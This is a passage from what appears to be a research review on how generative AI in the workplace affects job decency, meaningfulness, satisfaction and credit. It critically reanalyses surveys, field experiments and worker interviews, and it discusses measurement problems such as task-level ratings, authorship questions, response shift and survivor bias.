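If claims handlers react the same way, a drafting system could make the rest of their day seem duller, including the phone calls they still make themselves. The experiments do not show that working with AI is itself less meaningful. The second task may have felt tedious only because the first had been so easy, and people who switch between working with and without AI every day might get used to it. The participants also had no stake in the emails, because no real customer or colleague would read them.

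How people share the work with AI also affects satisfaction. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that giving people a passive role in the early, creative part of a writing task can reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of the result. Better writers may lose more than others. The handler who receives a finished draft is in a similar position, so the insurer might do better to let her decide what the letter should say before the system writes it.

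A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble had more encouraging results. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 of the company's professionals spend a day developing product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. People who worked alone with AI reported nearly half a standard deviation more excitement, energy and enthusiasm than those who worked alone without it. They also reported less anxiety and frustration.

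The participants were employees working on problems from their own business, which makes the result more relevant than one from an online writing task. But they had the tool for only a day, so some of their excitement may have come from trying something new, and nobody had yet raised their targets because of the tool.

Another field experiment shows that the effect can depend on a worker's skill, a difference that an average for the whole company would not show. At a telemarketing company, AI found potential customers and human agents then tried to persuade them. Merola and colleagues report that this improved the performance of higher-skilled agents but could put lower-skilled ones at a disadvantage, because more of their remaining cases were difficult. In interviews that Jia and colleagues held for the study, the skilled agents described positive emotions and the less skilled agents negative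 ones.

One widely cited result has been discredited. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that 82% of scientists at a large company had become less satisfied with their work after it introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Articles published before the announcement may still cite it.

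### Decency, meaning and satisfaction

None of these studies gave workers a full decent work questionnaire, so the evidence on *decency* covers working conditions one at a time. It is most consistent on pay and hours, which have changed little so far. Besides the Danish records, this evidence includes OECD case studies at 90 firms. In 84% of the cases, people reported that wages had stayed the same for the workers most affected by AI.

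The findings on work intensity and working time are mixed. *Comparative report on the links between job quality, digitalisation, technology, and globalisation* (Thil, Barslund and colleagues, 2024) analysed the European survey of 2021 and found that people with more exposure to AI worked at a faster pace but were also more satisfied with their working time, had a better work-life balance and received more training. Medium-skilled workers were at greater risk of negative effects. The data predate ChatGPT and measure exposure to AI rather than use of it.

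AI users feel less secure in their jobs. In Finland, 15.5% of them feared that technology would replace their work, compared with 5.4% of people in workplaces without AI. The overall share with this fear was about 8% in both 2018 and 2023, and people who had it in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to become unemployed later. But workers may not know what their employers intend. In surveys that Merola and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

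Algorithmic management raises the clearest concerns about decent work. According to Eurofound, 17% of EU workers said in 2024 that a computer program monitored their performance at least to some extent, as did 35% of workers in financial services. About 26% said a program decided some element of their work, but only 15% of all workers had both such a program and a clear procedure for challenging it. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the EU, found that exposure to AI at work was associated with slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction. Its measure of exposure combined AI systems with automated tracking and task allocation, so the result does not show whether a drafting tool would have the same effect as a program that tracks workers.

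There is less evidence on *meaningfulness*. The strongest causal evidence is the small loss that Nikolova and colleagues found, but it concerns robots. Generative AI users in the 2024 survey reported less monotony, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports that meaningful work helps explain why people who collaborate with AI are more engaged. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes research in which people found work more meaningful when they interacted with AI directly, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. If that is right, the handler's signature could help keep her work meaningful, provided that she really makes the decision. None of the large surveys described here measured the same people's sense of meaning before and after they started using generative AI.

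Researchers have more evidence about satisfaction, but the results depend on how they ask. Most AI users in the OECD surveys said that AI had made their jobs more enjoyable, and employees at Procter & Gamble felt better after a day of using it. When Bryson and colleagues compared similar Finnish workers and asked about the job as a whole, they found no clear difference in satisfaction. These findings are compatible, because a worker can enjoy using a new tool while her pay, manager and prospects, which also affect her satisfaction, stay the same. Higher satisfaction also would not show that her conditions had improved. In a survey of more than 10,000 Japanese workers cited by Green and colleagues, AI adoption was associated with both greater job satisfaction and more stress.

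## What workers say in interviews

If a survey shows that a claims handler is less happy with her job than she was a year ago, an interviewer can find out that her hours are fine but it bothers her when customers thank "the system" for letters she corrected. Ghosh and colleagues, unusually, interviewed workers about both decency and meaning. Most of their interviewees were imagining AI at work rather than describing their experience of it, so the results are best read alongside interviews with people who already use it.

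### Twenty-four workers and an AI of their choice

Between January and April 2024, the researchers interviewed 24 people, eight each from IT, restaurants and healthcare. The IT workers were mostly engineers. The restaurant workers were four waiting staff, two floor leaders, a bartender and a cook. The healthcare workers were all doctors. In the first half of each one-hour interview, people described their present jobs. In the second half, they imagined working with an AI of their choice and answered the same questions about that future.

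The questions covered the six aspects of decency listed earlier, from working hours to working conditions, and nine aspects of meaningfulness:

- whether the job is meaningful overall
- relationships with colleagues
- how well the worker's goals match the employer's
- how coworkers treat them
- autonomy
- skill variety
- how stimulating the tasks are
- social image, meaning what other people think of someone who does this job
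- credit and recognition for their own work

IT workers pictured AI as assistants that summarise meetings and suggest code, restaurant workers often pictured robots that take orders and serve food, and doctors pictured systems that fetch patient histories and check scans. All the IT workers already used language models, but only two restaurant workers had tried ChatGPT. Six of the doctors worked in Asia and seven of the restaurant workers in Europe. Differences between sectors could therefore reflect the kind of AI people imagined or the country they worked in, as well as the work itself.

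### What they expected

Five of the eight IT workers and five of the eight doctors expected AI to shorten their hours. The doctors worked 50 to 75 hours a week, and none considered that appropriate. Six restaurant workers expected no change, because AI does not affect when customers arrive. One IT worker said his hours would fall only if his employer asked for the same amount of work as before.

Five doctors expected to earn less. Three of them thought hospitals would recover the cost of AI from salaries, and two thought fewer patients would come. In each sector, three people expected their jobs to become less secure.

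Twenty-one of the 24 workers interviewed found their present work meaningful. The other three, all restaurant workers, found their jobs routine and expected them to stay boring. Eighteen expected to find their work meaningful in the future, so only three people, two in IT and one doctor, expected to lose meaning they now had. The doctor was content to work with AI as long as he kept the main role. He said "there is no place for me" if AI also diagnosed patients and prescribed their medicines.

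More people, ten of the 24, worried that they would get less credit: four restaurant workers, four doctors and two IT workers. But all eight restaurant workers expected their social image to improve because people would see that they could work with AI.

### Recounting the answers

Ghosh and colleagues sum up each sector's answers on each topic with an arrow or a dash. An upward arrow means most people expected an improvement, or positive expectations clearly dominated. A downward arrow means most expected a decline, or answers were split between "no change" and "worse". A dash means most expected no change, or answers were evenly mixed.

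These rules overlap. If six people expect no change and two expect a decline, the researchers could use a dash because most expect no change, or a downward arrow because the answers are split between no change and decline. They did not always make the same choice.

The table compares their main conclusions with the answers they report. A conclusion "holds" here if at least five of the eight workers expected the change.

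| Sector | Conclusion | Answers | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | Shorter hours | 5 shorter, 3 doubtful | Yes |
| IT | Better working conditions | 8 no change in environment or culture, though 2 of them expected more advanced facilities | No |
| IT | Worse social image | 5 no change, 2 worried | No |
| IT | Less credit | 6 still appreciated, 2 less | No |
| Healthcare | Shorter hours | 5 shorter, 3 no change | Yes |
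| Healthcare | Lower pay | 5 lower, 2 no change | Yes |
| Healthcare | Worse social image | 6 no change, 1 worse, 1 more genuine respect | No |
| Healthcare | Less credit | 4 less, 4 no change | Half |
| Restaurants | Longer or otherwise worse hours | 6 no change, 2 worse | No |
| Restaurants | Weaker ties with colleagues | 5 less contact, 3 more | Yes |
| Restaurants | More autonomy | 7 no change, 1 more | No |
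| Restaurants | Better treatment by coworkers | 7 no change, 1 better | No |
| Restaurants | Better social image | 8 better | Yes |

The researchers' conclusions do not consistently match the number of workers who raised a concern, most clearly on job security. Nine of the 24 workers expected to be less secure, yet the researchers report no change in any of the three sectors. They later write that participants did not see AI as a threat to their job security. Only three of the 16 IT workers and doctors feared for their social image, but the researchers report a decline in both groups.

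The conclusion about restaurant hours also rests on very little evidence. The researchers explain it by the burden of supervising and correcting AI, but only one worker expected longer hours, reasoning that an AI's mistakes would be bigger than a person's. The other dissatisfied worker expected shorter hours and feared losing wages. The more cautious claim in the article's abstract, that restaurant workers foresaw no improvement in their hours, is accurate.

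The researchers treat split answers as a decline because, they say, "no change" would suggest nobody was concerned. That makes sense for a designer who wants to know what could go wrong, but it describes a group's expectations poorly, particularly if the same rule would count job security as declining everywhere.

According to the abstract, IT workers and doctors expect better hours but a worse social image, while restaurant workers expect a better social image. A recount supports the findings on better hours and on restaurant workers' image, but not the finding that IT workers and doctors expect a worse one. A safer claim would be that doctors are divided over whether they will get less credit.

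A recount also has weaknesses, because some sets of answers do not add up to eight and some do not fit a single category. For example, the researchers paraphrase seven IT workers as expecting to keep their autonomy "if not" increase it, so the reported improvement in autonomy could be right for some of them.

### Eight interviews, two readings

Ghosh and Sadeghian (2024), in *The Impact of AI on Perceived Job Decency and Meaningfulness*, had already reported on eight IT workers, apparently the same eight as in the 2026 article, since the mix of jobs and many of the quotations are identical. The 2024 case study concluded that AI would improve decency considerably and leave meaningfulness the same. In the 2026 article, they found improvements in several aspects of meaningfulness and declines in social image and credit, although in both versions five of the eight men expected no change in their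 social image.

A few answers also changed category. In the 2024 paper, one man said that he "would only engage in something meaningful", whatever happened with AI. In the 2026 article, he seems to be one of two who expected their work to lose its meaning because AI could take it over. In the 2024 paper, one man said pay made his job meaningful and two said learning did. In the 2026 article, nobody names pay and three name professional growth. Ghosh and Sadeghian also wrote that the men were worried about job insecurity, which the later article reports as unchanged.

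These differences in judgement are small, but in a group of eight, each answer is an eighth of the result. Neither publication reports whether a second person coded the answers independently.

### Making things and fixing them

People who already use AI often say their work has shifted from making things to correcting them. *AI and Job Quality* (2022), published by the non-profit Partnership on AI before ChatGPT was released, draws on journals and interviews from call centre agents in India, data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse workers in the United States. The annotators used to trace the outlines of objects in images by hand, and some saw this as a craft or an art. They said that after software took over most of the tracing, they spent less time creating and more time "fixing" or "cleaning" its output.

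A strong majority of the annotators still preferred working with the software. It was faster, it spared them from redrawing the same object in hundreds of video frames, and some felt less tired at the end of a shift. They disliked it when it made mistakes, because hunting for errors felt more painstaking than drawing the whole outline themselves. An interviewer would need to ask both whether they liked the tool and how it affected their craft to learn about the relief as well as the loss of craft.

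*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company, about a year after it began to introduce AI. One engineer said that writing code had been "sort of who I was", and that he now prompted an AI and read what it wrote. Another had been proud of how quickly he could find his way around a large program, a skill that no longer mattered much.

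All ten engineers said something that the researchers classed as a loss of meaning or satisfaction, compared with one of the three testers, one of the three architects and none of the five managers. Alami and colleagues suggest that the loss is greatest where AI takes over the work in which people use their expertise. Testers already judged other people's work, so judging a machine's work took less away from them. If this is right, a claims handler who sees herself as a decision-maker should mind AI drafting her letters less than one who takes pride in writing them.

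One relevant remark in an interview was enough for an engineer to count towards the "ten out of ten", so someone who liked nearly everything about the change but missed one part of the old job would be included. The figure therefore does not show that all ten found their work less meaningful overall. The interviewers also asked what concerned people and how they were coping, which invites complaints. The researchers attribute almost the same sentence, about a product that "feels like something I didn't make anymore", to two different engineers.

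A single rating would hide the mixed feelings of one of the architects. He said that AI was taking away the fun parts of his job and that he was now "just a prompt monkey", but he was enthusiastic that he "suddenly had a developer" in his back pocket to build prototypes for him. On a scale from 1 to 7, he might choose 4, and so might a colleague with no strong feelings.

Other programmers are much happier. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed experienced developers and observed others at work. Those surveyed rated their enjoyment of coding with AI agents, compared with coding without them, at an average of 5.11 out of 6. One said it was like discovering computers all over again. This may be partly because they mostly used the agents as collaborators and kept control of the design.

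Anthropic interviewed 53 of its own staff for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) and found mixed reactions. One, who had programmed for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another had expected to be bored or scared, but realized that they had always enjoyed the results of writing code more than the writing itself. Staff estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. They may have played down their complaints, because they work for the company that makes the tool and their answers were not anonymous.

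Mortimer's account of meaning helps explain why people doing similar work disagree. An engineer who values writing software loses far more when an AI writes it than one who values having software that works. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers may become disenchanted if they depend on the rush of being absorbed in a problem, enjoy learning new programming languages, or like discussing code with other people.

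### Similar software, different employers

Interviews can also show how an employer's decisions change the effect of a tool. The Indian call centre agents who spoke to Partnership on AI used software that suggested solutions to customers' problems and warned agents when a conversation sounded too emotional. Some employers told agents to treat this as advice. Others expected them to follow it except in extreme cases, though both groups had seen it make mistakes. The agents who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the service they gave. Some employers used the software's scores only for coaching, while others put them straight into performance reviews.

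An American warehouse worker described how monitoring affected her safety. Software timed each of her tasks and recorded when she fetched water or went to the toilet. People who fell behind often lost their jobs, so she and some colleagues skipped safe lifting techniques to keep up. She could explain that the fast pace made her workplace unsafe, whereas a questionnaire might have recorded the pace and the danger without connecting them. Workers in other warehouses said that AI helped them avoid mistakes with labels and packages, which made them prouder of their work.

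Bargaining power also matters. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 19 professional translators for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026). Some freelancers with long careers could turn down work that did not meet their standards. One translator with a permanent job felt pressure from their employer to use AI and work faster. A legal translator compared using an AI draft to boiling something on the stove, because "you can't turn your back to it" and the translator is responsible for the result. The claims handler who signs drafts is in much the same position, and how closely she can check them depends on her quota.

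Managers at the Danish company did not make AI compulsory, but they asked staff to rate their own AI use on a five-level scale and wanted them to reach the upper levels. A test manager found this uncomfortable and suspected that her colleagues were motivated by fear of losing their jobs. A worker may therefore use AI every day, and say it is voluntary, without feeling free to stop.

### Who gets the credit

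Interviewees keep bringing up credit and social image, though none of the questionnaires described earlier scores either one separately. Both are easy to confuse with authorship, the worker's own sense of having made something. The Danish engineer whose product no longer felt like his had lost authorship, even if his customers still praised him for the product.

How much credit workers get depends on what other people think they did. An Anthropic engineer built a complicated interface with Claude, and the company's designers were surprised that someone outside their field had managed it. The engineer replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." A claims handler might say the same about a good letter, even after spending twenty minutes correcting it.

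A doctor interviewed by Ghosh and colleagues described a subtler loss. Doctors earn respect by remembering small details about a patient that others have missed. He acknowledged that patients will benefit if an AI reminds every doctor of these details, but then no doctor will stand out for remembering them. He might still notice the details himself and do just as much for the patient, but he would lose a way to show that he is good at his job.

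Being asked for help by colleagues is also a form of recognition. The IT workers in the same study all expected closer relationships, because people would talk less about work and more about their lives. At Anthropic, about half the interviewees said that collaboration had not changed, but others had less contact with colleagues because they now asked Claude their questions instead. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, but admitted that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

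Social image applies to occupations as well as individuals. The restaurant workers expected people to think more highly of them for working with AI. An IT worker gave a good reason to doubt that this would last. He said that forty years ago people might have thought a colleague with a laptop was getting all the help, but now everyone has one and nobody thinks about it. Working with a robot would likewise stop impressing people once every waiter did it.

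People who already use AI at work often report worrying about how colleagues will judge them for it. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had its AI model interview 1,250 professionals for ten to fifteen minutes each. Of the 1,000 from the general workforce, 69% mentioned a social stigma attached to using AI at work. Among 125 writers, artists and other creative professionals, 70% mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of their AI use. A fact-checker kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and tells nobody how they do their work. A salesperson had heard colleagues call people lazy for sending emails written by AI.

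This stigma can give workers too much or too little credit for what they did. A writer who hides her use of AI may get credit for sentences she did not write, while a handler who uses it openly may get none for the errors she caught, because others assume the software did the work. One of the IT workers feared getting no credit, and imagined colleagues asking why they should talk to him when they could go to the AI.

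On a subjective account, credit and social image are part of what makes work meaningful for anyone whose work feels more worthwhile when others appreciate it. Tyssedal's account excludes them, because a family's need for a clear letter is a reason to write one no matter whom the family thanks.

The most convincing case for including credit is that workers can often tell from it whether they made a difference. If customers used to thank the handler for explaining things well and no longer do, she may have stopped explaining anything herself. But thanks are unreliable evidence. Two intensive care doctors said that patients rarely thank them, because patients arrive very ill and leave for another ward before they recover, yet few people would conclude that saving them was meaningless. The case for including social image is weaker still, because a robot that makes a waiter's work look modern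 does not make it more worth doing.

Credit also matters for decent work, because employers use it to decide pay and promotion. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that employers recognise and pay for the easily overlooked work of supervising and correcting AI. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) describes a related complaint from translators, that developers trained AI on translations they did years ago without permission, payment or recognition. It cites a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, in which more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work because of generative AI.

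### Why the counts are not percentages

Interviews are good for learning what can happen and why, but not how often. All eight restaurant workers expected a better social image. If they had been a random sample of all restaurant workers, that would give a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 100% for the true share. Six of the eight expected no change in their hours, which would give an interval of 35% to 97%. The researchers found their participants through social media and word of mouth, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

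Even a large set of interviews can be unrepresentative. Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals for its interviews through websites that pay people for small online tasks, and warns that they may be more positive about AI or more experienced with it than other workers. The participants also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI.

The 69% figure is also limited because it counts only people who mentioned stigma. Those who didn't mention it may never have encountered it, or may have spent the ten minutes talking about something else. Some descriptions of AI use may also be inaccurate. In the same interviews, 65% of people described AI's main role as augmenting their work. In Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which come from a different group of users, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation. People may have edited Claude's output after the conversation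 ended, or they may prefer to think of themselves as the ones doing the work.

To find out how often workers lose credit for their work, researchers would have to ask a representative sample the same question, ideally before and after an employer introduces AI. For instance, they could ask a claims handler who her customers and manager think wrote the last good letter she sent, and who actually wrote it.

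## Where the measures fail for AI-assisted tasks

Even a representative sample would not help much if the questions no longer fit the work. Psychologists wrote most of the questionnaires for whole jobs and assumed the person answering had done the work herself. An AI drafting system changes some of a claims handler's tasks but not others, and leaves her unsure how much of the result is hers.

### Rating tasks instead of jobs

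If the drafting system makes the handler's letters duller but gives her more time for phone calls, she has to average the two effects to answer a question about her job as a whole. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. A single rating for nursing would hide that difference, which matters if an AI system takes over only one of the two tasks.

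The obvious fix is to ask workers about each task separately. Ranjit and colleagues recruited 202 American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The workers rated tasks from O*NET's list for their own occupations, and the researchers kept the 171 tasks that at least three people knew well. For each task, workers answered 33 questions on a five-point scale, such as whether it felt pointless, whether they could decide how to do it, and whether it made them happy.

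Those tasks came from only 22 occupations. To cover more, the researchers told the language model GPT-4o to answer as a worker in each of 512 occupations, including claims adjuster, and rate that occupation's tasks, 10,131 in all. They inferred each task's exposure to AI from an index that matches tasks to patents for AI inventions. They then compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, all done mainly on a computer.

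| Question about the task | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed ones |
|---|---|
| Requires new ideas | +0.29 points |
| Makes me feel happy and positive | +0.13 |
| Leaves me free to decide how to do it | +0.11 |
| Makes me feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 |
| Requires responding to people's emotions | −0.21 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

Only these seven questions showed a difference that was both statistically clear and at least 0.1 points, the researchers' threshold for practical importance. That threshold is low, since it would be met if one worker in ten gave an answer one point higher. The confidence intervals for happiness (0.09 to 0.17) and freedom (0.08 to 0.15) also include values below it. The direct question about meaning, whether a task "feels meaningful and worthwhile", is not among the seven. The study therefore suggests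 that AI is slightly more likely to reach tasks that people enjoy and control, but not that the same is true of the tasks they find most meaningful.

The reliability of even this depends on the language model, which Ranjit and colleagues tested using the intraclass correlation. This is close to 1 if raters agree about which tasks score high and which score low. It averaged 0.634 among the workers alone and rose by 0.108, to 0.742, when the researchers added the model as another rater. They then shuffled the model's ratings so that they no longer related to the tasks, and the correlation still rose by 0.079. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding a steady rater of any kind. The rest, about 0.03, is evidence that the model's ratings reflected something about the tasks.

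The model's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers differed from one another. Errors of that size can cancel out over thousands of tasks, but only if they are unrelated to exposure. If the model tends to assume that technical work is creative, and patents mostly concern technical work, adding more tasks will only make the wrong answer look more precise. For example, the model rated planning and outlining by poets and other creative writers at 3.8 out of 4 for value, while people rated it 2.0.

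The best check is therefore the comparison based on human ratings alone. Its results matched those from the model's ratings on six of the seven questions, all except new ideas, which had shown the largest difference. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that people underestimated how novel their tasks were and that the model's ratings were more finely graded. But they also report that the model's ratings were more uniform than people's, and if the aim is to learn how workers experience their tasks, the model's ratings cannot override the workers' own. The findings on happiness and freedom are therefore better supported than the one on creativity.

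The researchers also asked 197 developers what an AI system for the same tasks should be like. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers aimed to make it polite, strict and imaginative. The two groups differed most on whether the system should be polite at the expense of honesty, and on this question the human ratings closely matched the model's. A claims handler would presumably prefer a system that tells her bluntly which part of a draft it is unsure about.

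Using the same workers' ratings, Ghia and colleagues tested a five-item scale of how pointless a task feels, based on David Graeber's theory. The scale was internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha = 0.88). For each standard deviation increase in a task's pointlessness score, workers' wish to hand it to an AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Yet the tasks that AI can reach are, if anything, slightly more enjoyable than the rest.

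### Why task ratings do not add up to a job

It is tempting to weight each task by its share of working time and call the result the meaningfulness of the job. Suppose the handler rates her tasks from 1 to 7:

| Task | Rating | Share of time before AI | Share of time after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Writing decisions | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| Checking drafts | 3 | 0% | 20% |
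| Telephoning claimants | 6 | 30% | 50% |
| **Weighted average** | | **4.3** | **4.5** |

The average rating rises because she spends more time on the phone, yet she could reasonably say that the job now means less to her. She used to read a file to decide the claim, then phone the family to explain her own decision. Writing the decision connected the other two tasks. Rating each task separately misses that connection, which is what task identity is about.

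A task's rating also depends on how much of it a worker does. A call to a distressed family may deserve a 6 when she makes five a day and a 4 when she makes nine. Some tasks matter far out of proportion to the time they take. One visit a month to a family whose kitchen she helped get rebuilt might make the paperwork worth doing.

A list of tasks can miss the main change. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, 48 people, mostly software engineers, rated 26 aspects of programming with and without AI. Their ratings for writing, restructuring and fixing code differed little, so a survey that covered only those tasks would have shown almost no change. But with AI they reported less deep focus, less control over the design, fewer conversations with colleagues about technical problems and more switching between tasks.

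The name of a task also doesn't indicate how much of it the AI does. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much independence they gave AI coding agents, which carry out programming work in many steps. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. Two people doing the same task can therefore give the same kind of software very different amounts of independence.

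Researchers need ratings of the tasks and of the whole job, and a record of who does what. If the average task rating rises while the job rating falls, they can ask the handler why.

### Questions that assume one author

Hackman and Oldham's item about doing a complete piece of work dates from 1974, when it was usually clear which part of a job a machine did. The claims handler opens the file and signs the letter, and her system does the work in between. She could answer 7, because nobody else handles the claim, or 2, because she did not write the letter. Both answers would be honest, so a drop from 7 to 2 might mean only that she had started to read the question differently.

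In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 programming students rated how far their code was theirs after an AI agent had written most of it. Their answers were similarly scattered, covering the whole scale, and fourteen students credited themselves with 10% of the code or less. Many divided the credit, claiming the ideas for themselves and attributing the code to the agent, but a question about "the work" as a whole doesn't allow for that division.

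Students who had read more of the agent's code felt more ownership of it (a correlation of 0.43). But ownership correlated at least as strongly with how far they accepted AI coding agents in general (0.50), so the ownership question may partly measure opinions about AI. An insurer could then raise its claims handlers' scores by persuading them that AI is good, without changing who does the work.

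Experienced developers disagree just as much. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one who regards software as a craft asks, "What is my value by only defining some tasks." Another, who has coded for almost thirty years, never wants to write another line and feels that the agent types up their thoughts.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People did not feel that work was theirs when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. They did when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output. Some felt strong ownership of things they could not have made alone. People felt less ownership when they lost their own voice or did not understand the result. Whether they told others about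 using AI was often separate from how much ownership they felt, and depended on what people around them thought of AI use.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites research in which people were willing to claim authorship of text that they did not feel they owned, and recommends asking about both authorship and ownership. The handler claims authorship of every letter by signing it, whether or not it feels like hers.

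The repair is to replace the single question with several, and to ask them about one recent piece of work. Here are two invented handlers who each changed one word of a draft:

| Question about the last letter | Handler who approves | Handler who directs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what it should say? | The system | She did |
| Who wrote the first version? | The system | The system |
| How much did she change? | One word | One word |
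| Could she explain every sentence to the customer? | No | Yes |
| Does it feel like her work? | No | Yes |

The software's log of edits would be identical for both, so the insurer's own records would not show the difference. The answers about deciding and explaining are also easier to check than answers about a feeling. For example, a researcher could ask her to explain the letter.

### Standards that change with experience

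Suppose a handler rates her freedom at work as 5 out of 7 before the drafting system arrives and 5 again a year later. Her freedom may not have changed, or it may have fallen along with her idea of what counts as a lot of freedom. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call such a change in how people use the scale a *response shift*. The term also covers changes in what people care about and in how they understand a concept. For instance, the handler may now take "skill" to mean spotting errors.

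Response shift differs from adaptive preferences, in which people come to want less. A handler can want as much freedom as ever and still rate her freedom a 5 when she has less of it, because everyone around her now works from drafts.

The software engineers' ratings may contain an effect of this kind. People with at least five years of programming experience reported larger differences between working with and without AI than newer programmers. AI may have changed the experienced programmers' work more, but most of the newer programmers had worked without AI for two years at most, so they had less to compare AI-assisted work with. If that explains the gap, average ratings of AI-assisted work could improve simply because people who remember working without AI retire.

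Asking the same people twice does not solve the problem. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84% said AI had made them more productive. Among those who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI had worsened their concentration, mental load or feedback rose from 14% to 27%. The work may have got worse, or the engineers may have stopped making allowances for a new tool.

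One way to correct for changed standards is to ask the handler, a year later, to rate her old job again by the standards she has now. If she originally gave it a 5 and now gives it a 6, a 5 for her current job represents a loss. But she may remember the old job as better than it was.

*Anchoring vignettes* avoid relying on memory. A vignette is a short description of an imaginary worker, and respondents rate that worker on the same scale as themselves. Suppose the handler rates two of them:

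| Freedom at work, from 1 to 7 | Before AI | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who checks drafts and may correct only the spelling | 2 | 5 |
| Ben, who investigates each claim and writes his own letters | 5 | 6 |
| The handler herself | 5 | 5 |
| **Her position** | **Level with Ben** | **Level with Ana** |

Her own score has not changed, but she has gone from having as much freedom as Ben to having as little as Ana. Researchers would analyse her position relative to the vignettes instead of her raw score.

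The method assumes that the handler pictures Ana's and Ben's jobs the same way both times and judges them by the standard she applies to her own. The first assumption is hard to guarantee for AI-assisted work, because "checks drafts" may suggest something quite different to her after she has done it for a year. The vignettes should therefore spell out what Ana and Ben may change and how long they have. Vignettes also correct only for how people use the scale. If the handler no longer cares about writing, researchers will find out only by asking how important it is to her.

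### People the surveys leave out

A survey of employees can show an improvement because the unhappiest ones have left. For example, an insurer might have 100 claims handlers, half of whom rate the meaning of their work at 6 and half at 3, for an average of 4.5. If the insurer introduces AI and dismisses 40 of those who answered 3, the average among the remaining 60 is 5.5, although nobody's work has become more meaningful.

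The people missing from later surveys may differ from the rest in other ways, including gender. The ILO estimates that in high-income countries, 41% of women's employment is potentially exposed to generative AI, compared with 28% of men's. Nearly 10% of women's employment is in the highest exposure group, compared with 3.5% of men's. If employers cut the most exposed jobs, a disproportionate number of the missing people will be women.

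Researchers can account for dismissals by following everyone who was employed at the start, including those who leave, and reporting separately how many have lost their jobs. They should not invent a meaning score for someone who has no work to rate. People whom an employer never hired are harder to find, because nobody keeps a list of them. The ILO's early signs of fewer junior posts come from employment data. To learn what young people who miss out on those posts do instead, researchers could follow a year's graduates or unsuccessful applicants.

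The people who label images, rank a model's answers and remove violent material for AI systems are another group. They have work, but for a different company and often in a different country. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) describes ILO surveys of such workers in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. Some worked for outsourcing companies and others found small tasks on digital platforms. About half were educated in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

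A formal contract was not reliable evidence of decent work for employees of outsourcing companies in India and Kenya. These employees usually had formal contracts, but the contracts often failed to protect them from arbitrary dismissal or unexplained deductions from their pay. More than half of those in India had no social security coverage. Outsourcing employees in India earned $2.20 an hour, compared with $3.90 for platform workers. In Kenya both groups earned $1.10.

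Data workers in both countries averaged over 40 hours a week, often with night shifts. Some who screen harmful content had to complete a task every 50 seconds. Rani and Williams add that threats in confidentiality agreements can keep workers from seeing an independent doctor. These agreements may also make workers wary of answering a researcher's questions.

Other surveys have similar findings. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites Oxford's Fairwork project, which surveyed more than 700 platform workers and found that none of the 15 platforms it assessed did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It also cites an Equidem survey in which 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm.

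These workers' conditions are irrelevant to whether the claims handler's own job has improved, but they matter to whether AI has made work better overall. Averaging them into the insurer's results would make little sense, because one model may serve thousands of companies, and no formula can divide harm to an annotator, such as insomnia, among them. Rani and Williams propose requiring AI companies to disclose where their training data come from and to undergo independent audits of working conditions. The insurer could then publish the audit next to its own staff survey.

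### Results that go out of date

Ghosh and colleagues conducted interviews in early 2024 and published them in October 2026. Such delays are normal in research, but they now span several generations of software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites METR's finding of a slowdown with tools from early 2025, and a later finding that adopting newer agents was associated with a lasting rise in the number of code changes developers completed. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tools.

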